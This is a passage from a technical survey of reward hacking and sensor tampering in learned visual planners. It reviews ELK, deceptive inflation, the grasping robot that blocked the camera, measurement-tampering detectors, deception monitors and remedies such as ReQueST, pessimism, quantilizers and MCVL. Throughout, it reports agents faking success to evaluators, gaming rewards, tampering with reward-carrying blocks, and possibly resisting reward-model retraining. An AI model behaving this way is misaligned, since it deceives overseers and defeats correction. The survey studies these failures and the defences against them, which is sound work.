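Hibbard proves for a small example that the agent does not tamper with its observations. Three on-off variables follow a fixed rule, except that one of them has a 1 per cent chance of breaking it at each step. The agent sees two of the variables, can overwrite both readings, and gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly states the value of the third. If it believes the third variable is on with probability $p$, its best expected utility is the larger of $p$ and $1-p$. Real readings keep this value close to 1. If the agent overwrites them, the random breaks accumulate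 and the value drifts towards ½, so the agent does better by leaving the readings unchanged.

Hibbard acknowledges that the approach has limits. He supports it with examples rather than a proof for a broad class of agents. The designer has to describe "the middle drawer" in a way that matches some structure in the learned model, and the model may not contain such a structure. In a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model has no reason to keep observing.

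The model also has to be accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* argues that agents with inaccurate models will fail in much simpler ways, for example by mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. But a planner can also exploit errors in the inferred state, so defining utility on that state removes the incentive to fake images while leaving the incentive to exploit the model.

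*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) formalises the difference by splitting each state into an inner state and a delusion that distorts what the agent receives. A utility that depends only on the inner state gives the agent no incentive to delude itself, whereas a utility equal to the reward signal reaches its maximum in any state where the delusion fixes the signal at 1. The paper also distinguishes a less direct route, in which an agent that learns its utility function from evidence may shift the evidence towards a function that is easier to satisfy. A robot whose reward model learns from human labels could do this by influencing the labels.

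In *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, Everitt and Hutter (2018) group such failures by the source of the reward, which may be a preprogrammed function, a person, or a function learned through interaction. Their agent is part of its environment, so its actions can alter its own reward function or policy. An agent that plans as if its policy will never change overlooks these effects, while one that models them can plan to cause or avoid them. A later test environment makes the reward physical by having movable blocks carry it.

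Everitt and Hutter measure misalignment as the expected gap between the agent's utility and the true utility over the histories that its own policy produces. The same image-based utility can therefore be well aligned for a robot that only pulls handles but badly aligned for one that has discovered the photograph.

### A vault guard scored on video

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, applies the problem to an agent built like a visual planner. The agent guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A predictor uses recent camera video and a candidate action sequence to predict what the camera will show. People judge whether the diamond looks safe in the predicted video, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and a search picks the actions whose predicted video that model rates highest.

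An action sequence too complicated for people to follow might replace the diamond with a fake or make the camera show an old picture. The predicted video would be accurate, and people would be right that it shows a diamond.

Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor must represent the tampering, because it could not predict the video otherwise. They therefore want to train a *reporter*, an extra output that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. The obvious training data are situations simple enough for people to know the answers.

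Two different reporters fit these data equally well. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's internal representation into an answer. A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the video would answer. They disagree only when the video would fool the person, and the training data contain no such cases. Adding more labels of the same kind doesn't distinguish the two, because each label records what a person concluded from the video and the actions. If some videos do fool the labellers, their mistakes favour the human simulator.

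The report proposes a series of remedies and gives a counterexample to each:

| Proposal | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| A person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and labels the result. | The reporter simulates a person who checks for every trick people could think of, and misses tricks that no person understands. |
| AI assistants help people understand more. | Training may give the predictor knowledge more cheaply than assistants can explain it. |
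| People adopt the most predictive model of the world that a search can find. | That model may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond". |
| Training penalises complex reporters. | Translating a huge predictor may be more complex than simulating a person. |
| Training penalises slow reporters. | Simulating a person may also be faster. |
| Training penalises reporters that use late stages of the prediction. | The predictor may establish that people will be fooled before it establishes whether the theft happens. |
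| Training penalises reporters that work with many different predictors. | A human simulator can check for the expected predictor and answer nonsense with any other. |
| Training penalises answers that are inconsistent across situations. | A reporter may learn to look consistent without being honest. |

Christiano and colleagues reject a proposal if they can describe a plausible situation in which it fails. Their counterexamples therefore show that the proposals don't guarantee honest answers, but not that ordinary training would produce a human simulator. The report contains no experiments. They consider the penalty on slow reporters and the consistency checks more promising than the table suggests, because both might work with the right training data. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50 per cent.

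The Alignment Research Center then held a contest for further ideas. Its *ELK prize results* describes a strategy that uses pairs of worlds with identical camera images, one with a safe diamond and one with a hacked camera. A human simulator must give the same answers in both, so training could reward reporters whose answers depend on what is actually happening. The center's later research plan, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, aims to distinguish cases where the predictor forecasts that the diamond will stay from cases where it forecasts that someone will tamper with the cameras.

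### What people's judgments leave undetermined

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses how people compare behaviour they only partly observe. They form beliefs about the underlying states from what they see, and judge the behaviour by its expected return under those beliefs. The standard method of learning from comparisons ignores this and learns a return based on how the behaviour looks.

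Suppose people who see the image of the open drawer believe with probability 0.9 that it is real and with probability 0.1 that it is a photograph. Their judgments then depend only on the average

$$0.9\,G(\text{open}) + 0.1\,G(\text{photograph}).$$

The true returns, 1 for the open drawer and 0 for the photograph, give an average of 0.9. Returns of 0 for the open drawer and 9 for the photograph give the same average, but a planner that maximised them would always choose the photograph. Even with unlimited comparisons and exact knowledge of people's beliefs, a learner could not tell from judgments of this image which pair of returns is correct. Lang and colleagues characterise this *ambiguity* exactly and show that it disappears in some tasks.

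They also classify what an agent does when it maximises the learned return. Write $J$ for a policy's expected true return, $J_{\text{obs}}$ for its expected apparent return, and $\bar E^+$ and $\bar E^-$ for the average amounts by which people overestimate and underestimate it. Then

$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = \bar E^+ - \bar E^- .$$

A policy that looks best but isn't has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the best policy, so the left side is larger for it. It must therefore have a larger $\bar E^+$, a smaller $\bar E^-$, or both. Lang and colleagues call the larger $\bar E^+$ *deceptive inflation* and the smaller $\bar E^-$ *overjustification*. The photograph is an example of deceptive inflation. A robot that opens the drawer and then wastes time holding it up to the camera is overjustifying its work. The theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation.

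Lang and colleagues' experiments use simulated people who judge software installation from logs, not images. In four settings, the standard method never found the best policy. A learner that knew the person's beliefs found it in three, though they attribute one of these successes to luck because the judgments left some ambiguity. In these experiments, deceptive inflation meant hiding error messages.

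### Two observed cases

In the best-known visual case, a simulated robot was trained on human comparisons to grasp objects. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes how the robot instead held its manipulator in front of the object, where it blocked the camera's view and made a grasp seem to have happened. The researchers dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as visual cues. The example shows that ordinary policy training can find such behaviour without planning or a model of the people who judge it. It is a single anecdote with a short animation, so we can't tell from it how often this happens.

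In a 2025 project at Stanford University, students trained a policy in a conventional simulator to move a robot's gripper to a target, while the vision-language model Gemma 3 scored images from a fixed camera. Before training, they compared the scores with how close the gripper actually was to the target. The correlation was 0.6 when both lay in a plane parallel to the image, but −0.2 when one lay behind the other.

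After training, more than 80 per cent of the gripper's final positions lay in a narrow corridor along the camera's viewing direction, and the policy reached the target in 7 per cent of attempts. When half of the simulations used a front view and half a side view, the success rate rose to 41 per cent.

The corridor is weaker evidence of faking than it looks, because the scores contained almost no usable information about depth. A policy that learned only to line up the gripper with the target on screen would also end up in the corridor, even if it never learned that stopping in front of the target was easier than reaching it. The reward model may also have missed depth cues that the image contained, such as the gripper's apparent size. The project tested one task with few training runs, but the improvement with two views shows that the camera angle caused much of the failure.

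### More cameras, other sensors and memory

A second camera helps because the robot then has to fake two images. In the photograph example, suppose each camera needs its own photograph, which takes another 5 steps. Faking $k$ cameras is then worth $0.99^{5k}$, compared with 0.69 for pulling the handle. With seven cameras the planner still chooses the photographs (0.70), but with eight it pulls the handle. If the robot pulled the handle successfully every time, four cameras would be enough. Extra sensors lower the value of faking, and better skills raise the value of doing the task, but a robot that finds one cable connecting all the cameras can fake every image at once. Christiano and colleagues recommend many independent sensors but don't want to rely on them, partly because sufficiently complex plans might defeat them all.

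Touch sensors can distinguish states that look the same on any camera. A contact sensor in the fingers would have detected that OpenAI's robot was not holding anything. But it would not identify what the fingers are holding, so a robot could trigger it by gripping the wrong drawer.

Designers can also check whether several sensors disagree. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) defines *measurement tampering* as manipulating several measurements at once to create the illusion of success. The paper introduces four text datasets, one of which represents the vault as short Python programs. One part of each program protects a diamond and another tries to steal it. Three measurements check the vault's shine, hardness and text description. In one example the diamond disappears, a hard rock passes the hardness test, and altered code fakes the other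 two results.

A language model first learns to predict the measurements. A detector then has to separate real successes from fake ones without any labelled fakes from the difficult cases. One detector learns from examples in which the measurements disagree, because disagreement suggests that tampering partly failed. This detector was the best method on stories about an AI with a profit target, although it was far from perfect. It also clearly beat simple baselines on a text-editing task. On a dataset about whether computer programs are correct, no method closed much of the gap to a model trained on true labels.

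Roger and colleagues wrote the tampering into the data themselves, so no agent was optimising against the detector. A thorough planner would also avoid plans that fool only some of the sensors, because those plans score badly. The informative cases where the sensors disagree would therefore have to come from weaker planners or from earlier in training.

An evaluator can also look at how the agent produced the final image. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a monitor to read a language-model agent's complete record of actions and report deception. A fixed verifier checks each report, and the agent loses reward if the verifier confirms it. Compared with the best alternative, success without deception was 15.3 per cent higher on a search task and 39.8 per cent higher on a shopping task.

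In the photograph example, faking gains 0.26 in predicted score, so an expected penalty above 0.26 would make the planner pull the handle. If the monitor caught only half of the fakes, the penalty for each fake it caught would have to exceed 0.53. Li and colleagues' theory assumes that the monitor sees everything relevant in the record. A robot's record contains its commands and its camera images, which may show the photograph going up but not what happens behind it.

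A world model with memory could use the same record automatically. For example, PlaNet's latent state can differ between the two plans even when the last image is the same, so a reward head on this state could score them differently. This is a practical version of Hibbard's proposal. A planner that encodes only the final image and compares it with a goal image gives both plans the same score.

Whether the latent state keeps the difference depends on its training. Once the photograph covers the lens, every later image shows the photograph, so the model can predict those images without tracking whether the drawer is open. In recordings where someone later takes the photograph down, the drawer's position affects the next image, so training on them would favor keeping that position in the latent state. The reward head also needs suitable labels. If they come from people who see only the video,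 it learns to score the photograph as a success. A sensor on the drawer during training would provide correct labels.

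## Remedies: labelling the optimiser's favourites, penalising uncertainty, limiting search

People can label only a small part of what an agent might do, so it matters which part they label. Suppose the reward model wrongly gives a high score to one plan in 1,000. A random sample of 700 plans has about an even chance of including none of these, while a planner that searches thousands will probably find one. Designers can look for such plans first and have people label them. They can also lower the score of any plan on which several networks disagree, or limit how much the agent searches.

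### Labels for imagined behaviour

ReQueST, short for *reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization*, searches for the reward model's errors before the agent acts. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*. The method has four steps:

1. Train a dynamics model on recorded behaviour, which can consist of random actions.
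2. Search inside that model for trajectories that would be useful to label.
3. Ask a person to label every step of them as good, unsafe or neutral.
4. Retrain the reward model and return to step 2, until the person is satisfied with its scores.

The reward model is an ensemble of $m = 4$ classifiers that predict the label $c$. Each label has a fixed reward, and $\hat r$ is the average of these rewards weighted by the predicted probabilities. The search in step 2 uses four objectives in turn. For a trajectory τ of $T$ steps with latent states $z$, they are

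$$
\begin{aligned}
J_+(\tau) &= \textstyle\sum_t \hat r_t && \text{highest predicted reward}\\
J_-(\tau) &= -\textstyle\sum_t \hat r_t && \text{lowest predicted reward}\\
J_u(\tau) &= \textstyle\frac1T\sum_t \frac1m\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(p_i(c_t)\,\Vert\,\bar p(c_t)\big) && \text{disagreement}\\
J_n(\tau) &= -\,\mathrm{mean}_{z,z'}\; e^{-\lVert z-z'\rVert} && \text{novelty}
\end{aligned}
$$

where $\bar p$ is the ensemble's average prediction and $z'$ runs over the states that already have labels. The trajectories with the highest predicted reward are the ones an agent would choose, so any mistakes among them are the most urgent to correct. Those with the lowest predicted reward add unsafe states, which are otherwise rare in the data. Disagreement finds cases where a label is likely to change the model, and novelty helps early on, when the disagreement is still unreliable.

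The search maximises $J(\tau)+\lambda\log p(\tau)$, where $p(\tau)$ is the trajectory's probability under the dynamics model. A small λ may produce trajectories too strange for a person to judge, while a large λ keeps them close to the recordings and may miss the errors.

Reddy and colleagues tested the method with simulated users, who labelled according to the true reward. In a navigation task, the agent started near a goal during training and in the opposite corner, next to a trap, during testing. After seeing a few demonstrations, the reward model wrongly gave high scores to positions beyond the goal. The first queries chosen for high predicted reward were at those positions, and the labels corrected the error. The final agent never entered the trap, while agents that had collected labels by acting in the training environment failed 75 per cent of the time. However, the queries in this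 task could place the agent anywhere on the map, which made the trap easy to find. When the starting position did not change, ReQueST did no better than the other agents.

In a car-racing game with camera images, ReQueST did better even without such a change. Most of its advantage came from more varied labels. Removing the low-reward queries, which showed the car going off the road, hurt performance most.

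The evidence for the high-reward queries is weaker. Leaving them out did not reduce the reward model's accuracy in the navigation task. But Reddy and colleagues measured that accuracy on positions spread evenly over the map, so an error counted the same whether or not a planner would go there.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) tests the choice of outputs to label more directly, using language models. Reward hacking persisted when the reward model was retrained on human labels of the original model's typical outputs. Including more of the outputs favoured by optimisation in the labelled sample reduced reward hacking, both in writing clinical notes and in a test of sycophancy. One way to draw such a sample is to optimise a model against the current reward model and filter its outputs.

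### ReQueST in a 3D arena

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) applied the method to first-person images and human labels in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*. The agent had to eat three apples by walking up to them. Two lay in the open, and the third was behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. In one version, the agent could fall off the edge of the arena.

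Twenty contractors explored the arena for 160 hours in total, which gave about 10 million frames for training the dynamics model. For the reward model, contractors watched 50-frame clips of predicted video and used a mouse to draw *reward sketches*, curves that showed how well the agent was doing at each moment. The curve rose as the agent approached an apple and dropped to its minimum when the agent was near the edge.

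The first 500 sketches covered clips of random actions. Rahtz and colleagues then ran a gradient search through both networks to find 100 clips with high predicted reward and 100 with low predicted reward, and had those sketched too. All 700 sketches took ten hours.

The reward model is a feedforward network that scores one predicted frame at a time. Like Talvitie's reward model, it is trained on predicted frames, but its labels come from people judging those frames rather than from the real game. If the dynamics model wrongly shows the agent still on the platform after it has stepped over the edge, a person will label the frame as safe. Refreshing the world model with new recordings can correct that kind of error.

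At decision time, the agent samples 128 random action sequences of 100 steps, executes the first 50 actions of the best one and plans again. This search is much weaker than the one that produced the queries, so the queries had already tested the reward model more severely than the planner would.

On average, the agent ate two of the three apples. An agent that moved at random ate one and fell off in about half of its episodes. A conventional reinforcement learning agent, trained on the true reward, learned to eat all three, but fell more than 900 times before learning to stay on the platform. ReQueST led to 3 to 20 times fewer falls, depending on the size of the arena. All the falls during its training were mistakes by the contractors.

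Performance levelled off after about 250 sketches. That test mixed both kinds of clip, so it does not show how much the 200 optimised ones contributed.

### The movable blocks

Another version of the arena tested tampering. The distance between two red blocks encoded the reward. The environment placed them about a metre apart for a reward of 0 and moved one of them $r$ metres further away for a reward of $r$. An agent could therefore change its own reward until the end of the episode by pushing the other block out of place.

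The conventional agent did this, pushing the blocks as far apart as possible, and barely learned to eat apples. Of the agents tested, only ReQueST's could do the task, although it sometimes touched a block in the smaller arenas, where the blocks were hard to avoid.

The experiment's design explains much of this result. ReQueST's reward came from the network that scored images, so moving the blocks did not increase its reward. The contractors had also been told to draw the lowest score whenever the agent came close to a block. The experiment shows that people can label a visible form of tampering before an agent tries it. Rahtz and colleagues point out that future systems may tamper in ways that people cannot recognise.

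### A hand-written bonus and other failures

The sketches rewarded closeness to an apple, so the agent would have maximised its reward by standing beside one forever. To make it eat the apples, Rahtz and colleagues added a hand-written bonus of 100 points. The agent received the bonus when the predicted reward reached 0.7 and then fell to 0.1 or less within 15 steps, as happens when an apple disappears.

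The agent sometimes earned the bonus by walking up to an apple and turning sharply away, then looking back and doing it again. Picking the best of 128 random plans was enough to find this trick. It worked because a single frame without an apple doesn't show whether the agent ate it or looked elsewhere. A reward model that received several frames at once could have distinguished the two. One such model was trained with simple labels instead of sketches, but it had only about ten examples of eating among the 500 random clips, and its agent barely managed one apple.

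In an appendix on failures, the researchers trace other errors. The dynamics model made apples flicker in and out of view, and the predicted reward fluctuated with them. Long predictions sometimes degraded into a jumble of colours. In one trial, the agent turned away from a visible apple. The planner had sampled a path to that apple, but the reward model had not responded to it.

The reward model's error on held-out sketches was a poor predictor of how well the agent would do, so Rahtz and colleagues chose the reward model's settings by running the agent in the arena. They note that this would not be possible for a dangerous task in the real world.

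### Subtracting disagreement

*Pessimism* needs no further labels. The designer trains several networks, averages their scores for each plan and subtracts a multiple of their disagreement:

$$\hat r_{\text{cautious}} = \mu - \lambda\sigma .$$

Here μ is the mean of the scores, σ their standard deviation and λ the strength of the penalty. Suppose four reward models score two plans for opening the middle drawer. The robot can pull the handle, or it can wedge its gripper into the gap above the drawer front, a move that does not appear in the training data.

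| Plan | Four scores | μ | σ | μ − σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pull the handle | 0.70, 0.74, 0.66, 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| wedge the gripper | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.54 |

A planner that uses the mean wedges its gripper into the gap, but with any λ above 0.43 it pulls the handle. Smith and Winkler's correction requires a separate estimate of each score's reliability, which the disagreement provides.

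The right λ depends on how many plans the planner compares. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), which applies pessimism to choosing the best of $N$ outputs, uses the standard bound that the largest of $N$ independent normal errors is on average at most $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ standard deviations. Setting λ to this value gives 3.4 for 300 plans and 4.5 for 30,000. If σ is the true standard deviation of each error, the chance that at least one of the 300 plans has a penalised score above its true value is about 10 per cent. But a penalty this strong also rules out many good plans that are unfamiliar.

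### LOMPO: pessimism from images

Training several image-prediction networks is expensive. Rafailov, Yu and colleagues (2020) avoid this in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Images with Latent Space Models*. Their method, LOMPO, has one encoder and one decoder but $K$ latent dynamics models. It trains a policy largely in imagination, from a fixed dataset. At each imagined step, a randomly chosen dynamics model supplies the next latent state, and the reward is

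$$
\tilde r_t=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\hat r\big(z_t^{(i)},a_t\big)-\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_i\big[\log f_i(z_t\mid z_{t-1},a_{t-1})\big].
$$

Here $z_t^{(i)}$ is a prediction by model $i$, and $f_i$ is the probability density that model $i$ assigns to the state actually used. The penalty grows when the models disagree about how likely that state was, so it reflects uncertainty about the dynamics but not about the reward.

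The policy's true return is guaranteed to be at least its penalised return if the penalty at every step is at least $\delta\, r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward and δ is the error in the dynamics model's probabilities. For γ = 0.99 and an error of one per cent, this minimum penalty equals the largest reward, so it would cancel everything the agent could earn. In practice, nobody knows δ, so Rafailov and colleagues use the disagreement instead, which the guarantee does not cover.

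The stand-in still worked well. The table compares LOMPO with direct imitation and with a similar method that has no penalty. A score of 0 means random behaviour and 100 means expert behaviour. Each of the first three rows is an average over three datasets of different quality.

| Simulated task | LOMPO | No penalty | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| walking | 80.8 | 48.5 | 10.9 |
| rotating an object with a robot claw | 90.5 | 86.5 | 21.5 |
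| turning a pen in a robot hand | 91.2 | 1.8 | 44.6 |
| opening a door, mixed data | 95.7 | 0.0 | 72.2 |
| opening a door, expert data only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 97.4 |

The last row shows that pessimism cannot make up for a lack of variety in the data. The expert recordings covered too few situations for the dynamics models to learn enough, although the same recordings sufficed for imitation.

Rafailov and colleagues also trained a real robot arm to close a drawer, using 1,000 existing recordings. The reward was the output of a classifier trained on 200 images labelled "open" or "closed". LOMPO's policy pushed the drawer in 24 of 25 trials but closed it fully in only 19. Neither the policy trained without a penalty nor a CEM planner that used a video model ever succeeded. The researchers suspect that the classifier sometimes classified a slightly open drawer as closed. A penalty on uncertain dynamics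 does not correct such errors in the reward model.

### When the networks are wrong together

The error of network $i$ is $b+e_i$, where $b$ is the error all the networks share and $e_i$ is its own. Averaging partly cancels the $e_i$, and the disagreement between networks measures how large they are, but $b$ remains in the average and doesn't show up in the disagreement. If all four reward models had given the wedging plan 0.95, σ would be zero and the planner would choose that plan at every λ.

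Networks trained on the same data often share errors. Reddy and colleagues train every member of their ensemble on all the labels and vary only the random seed, so all the members may learn the same shortcut, such as rewarding the position of the arm. LOMPO's dynamics models also share an encoder, so if the encoder drops a detail, none of the models can use it.

On the Wall task, the position labels were wrong. This may be why penalising disagreement among dynamics models helped less there than the round-trip check did.

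Reward models trained on different data can still share errors. Robometer and RoboReward were trained on different datasets, yet both overrated robots that opened the wrong drawer, perhaps because both started from Qwen3-VL. Averaging their scores would have kept the error, but re-rendering the images removed most of it.

### The same term with a plus sign

An agent that is still collecting data can have the opposite use for disagreement. In *Learning to Plan Optimistically* (Seyde, Schwarting and colleagues, 2020), several sets of dynamics, reward and value models each predict a policy's return, and the training objective is

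$$G=\mu_G+\beta\,\sigma_G .$$

The policy is cautious when β is negative and optimistic when β is positive. Seyde and colleagues train an optimistic policy to collect data and a second policy with β = 0 to perform the task. On visual control tasks, this improved learning efficiency by more than 20 per cent on average over other methods.

Whether to reward or penalise uncertainty depends on what happens after a mistake. Rewarding it suits an agent like PlaNet, whose new recordings correct its models. An agent with a fixed dataset can't collect new recordings, and a robot might break something while collecting them. ReQueST looks for behaviour that maximises predicted reward, minimises it, or maximises disagreement between its reward models, but it does so only in imagination, where a mistake uses up one label.

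### Stopping early and staying close

The simplest way to limit optimisation is to stop it early. This would have helped CEM on Wall, but Tian and colleagues found the best iteration by executing the plans from every iteration, which an agent cannot do before it acts. Choosing MPAIL2's best checkpoint has the same problem.

A KL penalty keeps a policy close to a trusted one, at the risk of also blocking improvement. Let $J_F$, $J_O$ and $J_H$ be the observed returns of the trusted policy, the best policy and a policy that hacks the reward. Let $D_O$ and $D_H$ be the distances of the last two from the trusted policy. A penalty of strength β ranks the best policy first only if

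$$J_O-\beta D_O>J_F \qquad\text{and}\qquad J_O-\beta D_O>J_H-\beta D_H .$$

With returns of 10, 20 and 50 and distances of 1 and 2, the first condition requires β below 10 and the second requires β above 30, so no value of β satisfies both.

In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) checked these conditions on four small gridworlds. They measured distance by how often policies visit each state and action, and trained ten sets of policies per gridworld. With KL divergence and one way of randomising the policies, a workable β existed in all ten cases on one gridworld and in none on the other three. With another way of randomising them, it existed in between 0 and 50 per cent of cases. The test allowed a different β for each case, which made a workable one easier to find. But the gridworlds were chosen to contain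 profitable hacks, so workable penalties may be more common elsewhere.

### Quantilizers and their cost bound

A *quantilizer* picks a plan at random from the best-scoring fraction $q$ of a trusted distribution, instead of picking the single best plan. The trusted distribution could be the plans that people would be likely to carry out. A 0.1-quantilizer ranks these plans by score and draws one from the top tenth. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes Jessica Taylor's idea.

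Let $D(a)$ be the probability of plan $a$ under the trusted distribution and $Q(a)$ its probability under the quantilizer. Keeping only the top fraction $q$ and rescaling it to a total of 1 multiplies each remaining probability by at most $1/q$. For any cost $c(a)$ that is never negative, the expected cost is therefore

$$\mathbb E_Q[c]=\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac1q\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)=\frac1q\,\mathbb E_D[c].$$

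Suppose one trusted plan in 1,000 breaks the cabinet, which counts as 100 units of damage. The expected damage from a trusted plan is then 0.1 units, and the expected damage from a 0.1-quantilizer is at most ten times that, or 1 unit. A planner that picks the highest-scoring plan could do 100 units of damage every time. The designer does not need to know what the damage is, only that trusted plans rarely cause it.

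No other method with the same protection gets a higher expected score than the quantilizer. If a method chose some plan more than $1/q$ times as often as the trusted distribution does, that plan might be the only harmful one, and the bound on expected harm would fail. Within this limit, the quantilizer puts as much probability as possible on the best-scoring plans.

A similar bound holds for taking the best of $N$ trusted samples, with $N$ in place of $1/q$. A plan can be chosen only if it is among the samples, which happens with probability at most $N\,D(a)$. The expected cost of random shooting with 300 trusted plans is therefore at most 300 times that of a single trusted sample. CEM has no such limit, because it moves its distribution after each round.

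The bound weakens when the agent chooses repeatedly. Each choice by a 0.1-quantilizer can make an action ten times as likely as under the trusted distribution, so ten choices can make a particular sequence $10^{10}$ times as likely. MIRI also notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and depend heavily on the trusted distribution. Choosing once among complete episodes avoids this compounding but prevents the agent from replanning.

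In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019), quantilization's guarantee holds when the score can overestimate a plan by any amount but underestimate it only by a bounded amount. If instead only the overestimates are bounded, either plain imitation or plain optimisation has the better guarantee.

Carey tested the method on three games by training networks to imitate only the best-scoring human recordings. Conventional reinforcement learning hacked the score in all three, and the quantilizers earned more true reward. A quantilizer did clearly better than a network that imitated every recording on a hopping robot game, but somewhat worse on the other two, including a pinball game played from images, the only game where the guarantee applied. The guarantee assumes exact sampling from the top fraction, which a network only approximates. With $q = 0.1$,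 the network would also have had just 38 of the 380 pinball recordings to learn from.

### Refusing updates that the present reward model disfavours

Modification-Considering Value Learning, or MCVL, limits what an agent learns from instead of how far its policy may move. It applies to agents that receive a reward from the environment, which may be corrupt, and that store their experience for training. The agent first learns a reward model and a value estimate from data that contain no hacking. When a later reward differs noticeably from the reward model's prediction, MCVL does the following:

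1. Copy the agent twice and train one copy with the new experience and the other without it.
2. Run both resulting policies from the same starting states.
3. Score both with the present reward model and value estimate.
4. Keep the experience if including it does not lower the score. Otherwise, discard it and restart the episode.

In one gridworld, the agent should push a box upwards, but a faulty cell gives 5 points, and repeatedly collecting them moves the box down. The copy of the agent that learns from these points returns to the cell to collect more. The current reward model does not count the points but does count the box moving the wrong way, so MCVL discards the experience.

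If the score $\hat J$ of each policy lies within ε of its true return $J$, then accepting an experience can cost at most 2ε. With π₊ for the policy trained on it and π₀ for the other,

$$J(\pi_+)\ge \hat J(\pi_+)-\varepsilon\ge \hat J(\pi_0)-\varepsilon\ge J(\pi_0)-2\varepsilon .$$

The bound covers one decision at a time, so small losses could add up over many decisions. It also requires accurate scores for policies that behave in new ways, which low training error does not guarantee.

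On four gridworlds and three simulated bodies, MCVL performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward. When Opryshko and colleagues removed MCVL's filter and trained on the frozen reward model, the agent still matched the true-reward agents on five of the seven tasks. But it hacked the reward on one gridworld, and in one run with a simulated four-legged robot, the predicted return rose far above anything achievable while true performance collapsed. The filter made training on the simulated bodies 1.8 to 4.2 times slower.

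MCVL cannot reject a hack that the reward model already scores highly. It also failed on a gridworld where stepping into a bucket made every tomato look watered, unless the researchers scored the policies with a model that tracked the tomatoes' real state. A world model that predicted only what the agent would see would have scored stepping into the bucket highly.

### What each remedy assumes

The remedies address different parts of the gap between a plan's score and its true value.

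| Remedy | Main assumption | Dynamics errors | Reward-model errors | Camera and encoder errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReQueST | People can judge predicted video correctly | no | yes, where the search finds them | no |
| Pessimism | Networks disagree where they are wrong | yes, with several dynamics models | yes, with several reward models | no |
| Quantilizer | Trusted behaviour rarely does harm | limited | limited | limited |
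| MCVL | Early data contain no hacking, and the scores are accurate | no | corrupt rewards only | only if the model tracks the real state |

The quantilizer's bound holds for every source of error because its proof makes no assumption about what causes the harm. The bound is weak when the harm is already common in the trusted distribution. In the drawer experiment by Luo and colleagues, the starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 14 per cent of attempts. If that policy is the trusted distribution, the bound on a 0.1-quantilizer's rate of wrong openings is 140 per cent, which rules out nothing. With $q = 0.5$, the bound is 28 per cent, about the rate that training against Robometer produced. ReQueST's labels suit this failure better, because a person watching the attempts would immediately see which drawer had opened.

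Limiting search works better than the other two remedies when an agent can hold a photograph in front of the camera. Labels from people who see only the predicted image would not help, and neither would an ensemble trained on those labels. A quantilizer would seldom choose the photograph, provided that the people whose behaviour it draws on seldom hold one up to the camera.

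## The dispute over building agents that maximise a learned evaluation

ReQueST, pessimism and quantilizers keep the same basic design, in which something searches for a high score and the designers correct the score or limit the search. The alignment researcher Alex Turner thinks the design itself is the mistake. In the essay *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard*, Turner calls robust grading unnecessary, extremely hard and unnatural. Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, replied that Turner's alternative runs into much the same difficulty.

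### Harm on the first attempt

Retraining a reward model on the agent's own behaviour corrects many errors, but the correction can come too late if the agent plans well. Such an agent may use its world model to find an untried plan that the reward model overrates. If the plan does irreversible harm, people will label the result correctly only after the harm is done.

This argument holds even if people's judgments are perfect but impractical to collect for every attempt, the reward model keeps training alongside the agent, and the agent aims only for a high predicted reward. Harm still follows if the reward model overrates some unfamiliar outcomes, the agent can work out how to reach them without practice, and doing so once causes lasting damage.

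In an extreme case, the agent gets access to the reward model's weights, computes the highest-scoring input by gradient descent, and plans how to produce it. When researchers optimise an image in this way for a classifier's "dog" output, the result doesn't look like a real dog. An agent that expects people to retrain its reward model may also try to stop them, since the retrained model would lead it to pursue outcomes that the current model scores lower.

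These conditions may not all hold. Better reward models may generalise well to unfamiliar outcomes, or the outcomes they score highest may be only slightly worse than the best ones. For a robot that opens drawers, a failed attempt usually wastes only time. The argument is also weaker for a policy that cannot plan, because it must find an exploit by chance before training can reinforce it.

People can sometimes correct a reward model before the agent acts. In ReQueST, they label imagined behaviour, which would catch a harmful plan if the designers' search found it before the agent did and people recognised the harm in the prediction. Designers could also penalise any outcome unlike those seen so far. Detecting novelty is easier than predicting reward because it only requires telling whether something is new. But the penalty changes the goal, and a powerful agent might then try to keep the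 world from changing.

### Turner's case against seeking high grades

Turner splits the agent into an *actor*, which proposes plans, and a *grader*, which scores them. In a visual planner, CEM is the actor, and the world model and reward model together are the grader. In Turner's example, the goal is to make diamonds. An actor that optimises only for high grades will prefer a plan that the grader wrongly predicts will make a million diamonds to one that would really make a thousand. Turner argues that this design sets the two parts against each other, because the actor searches for plans that exploit the grader's errors.

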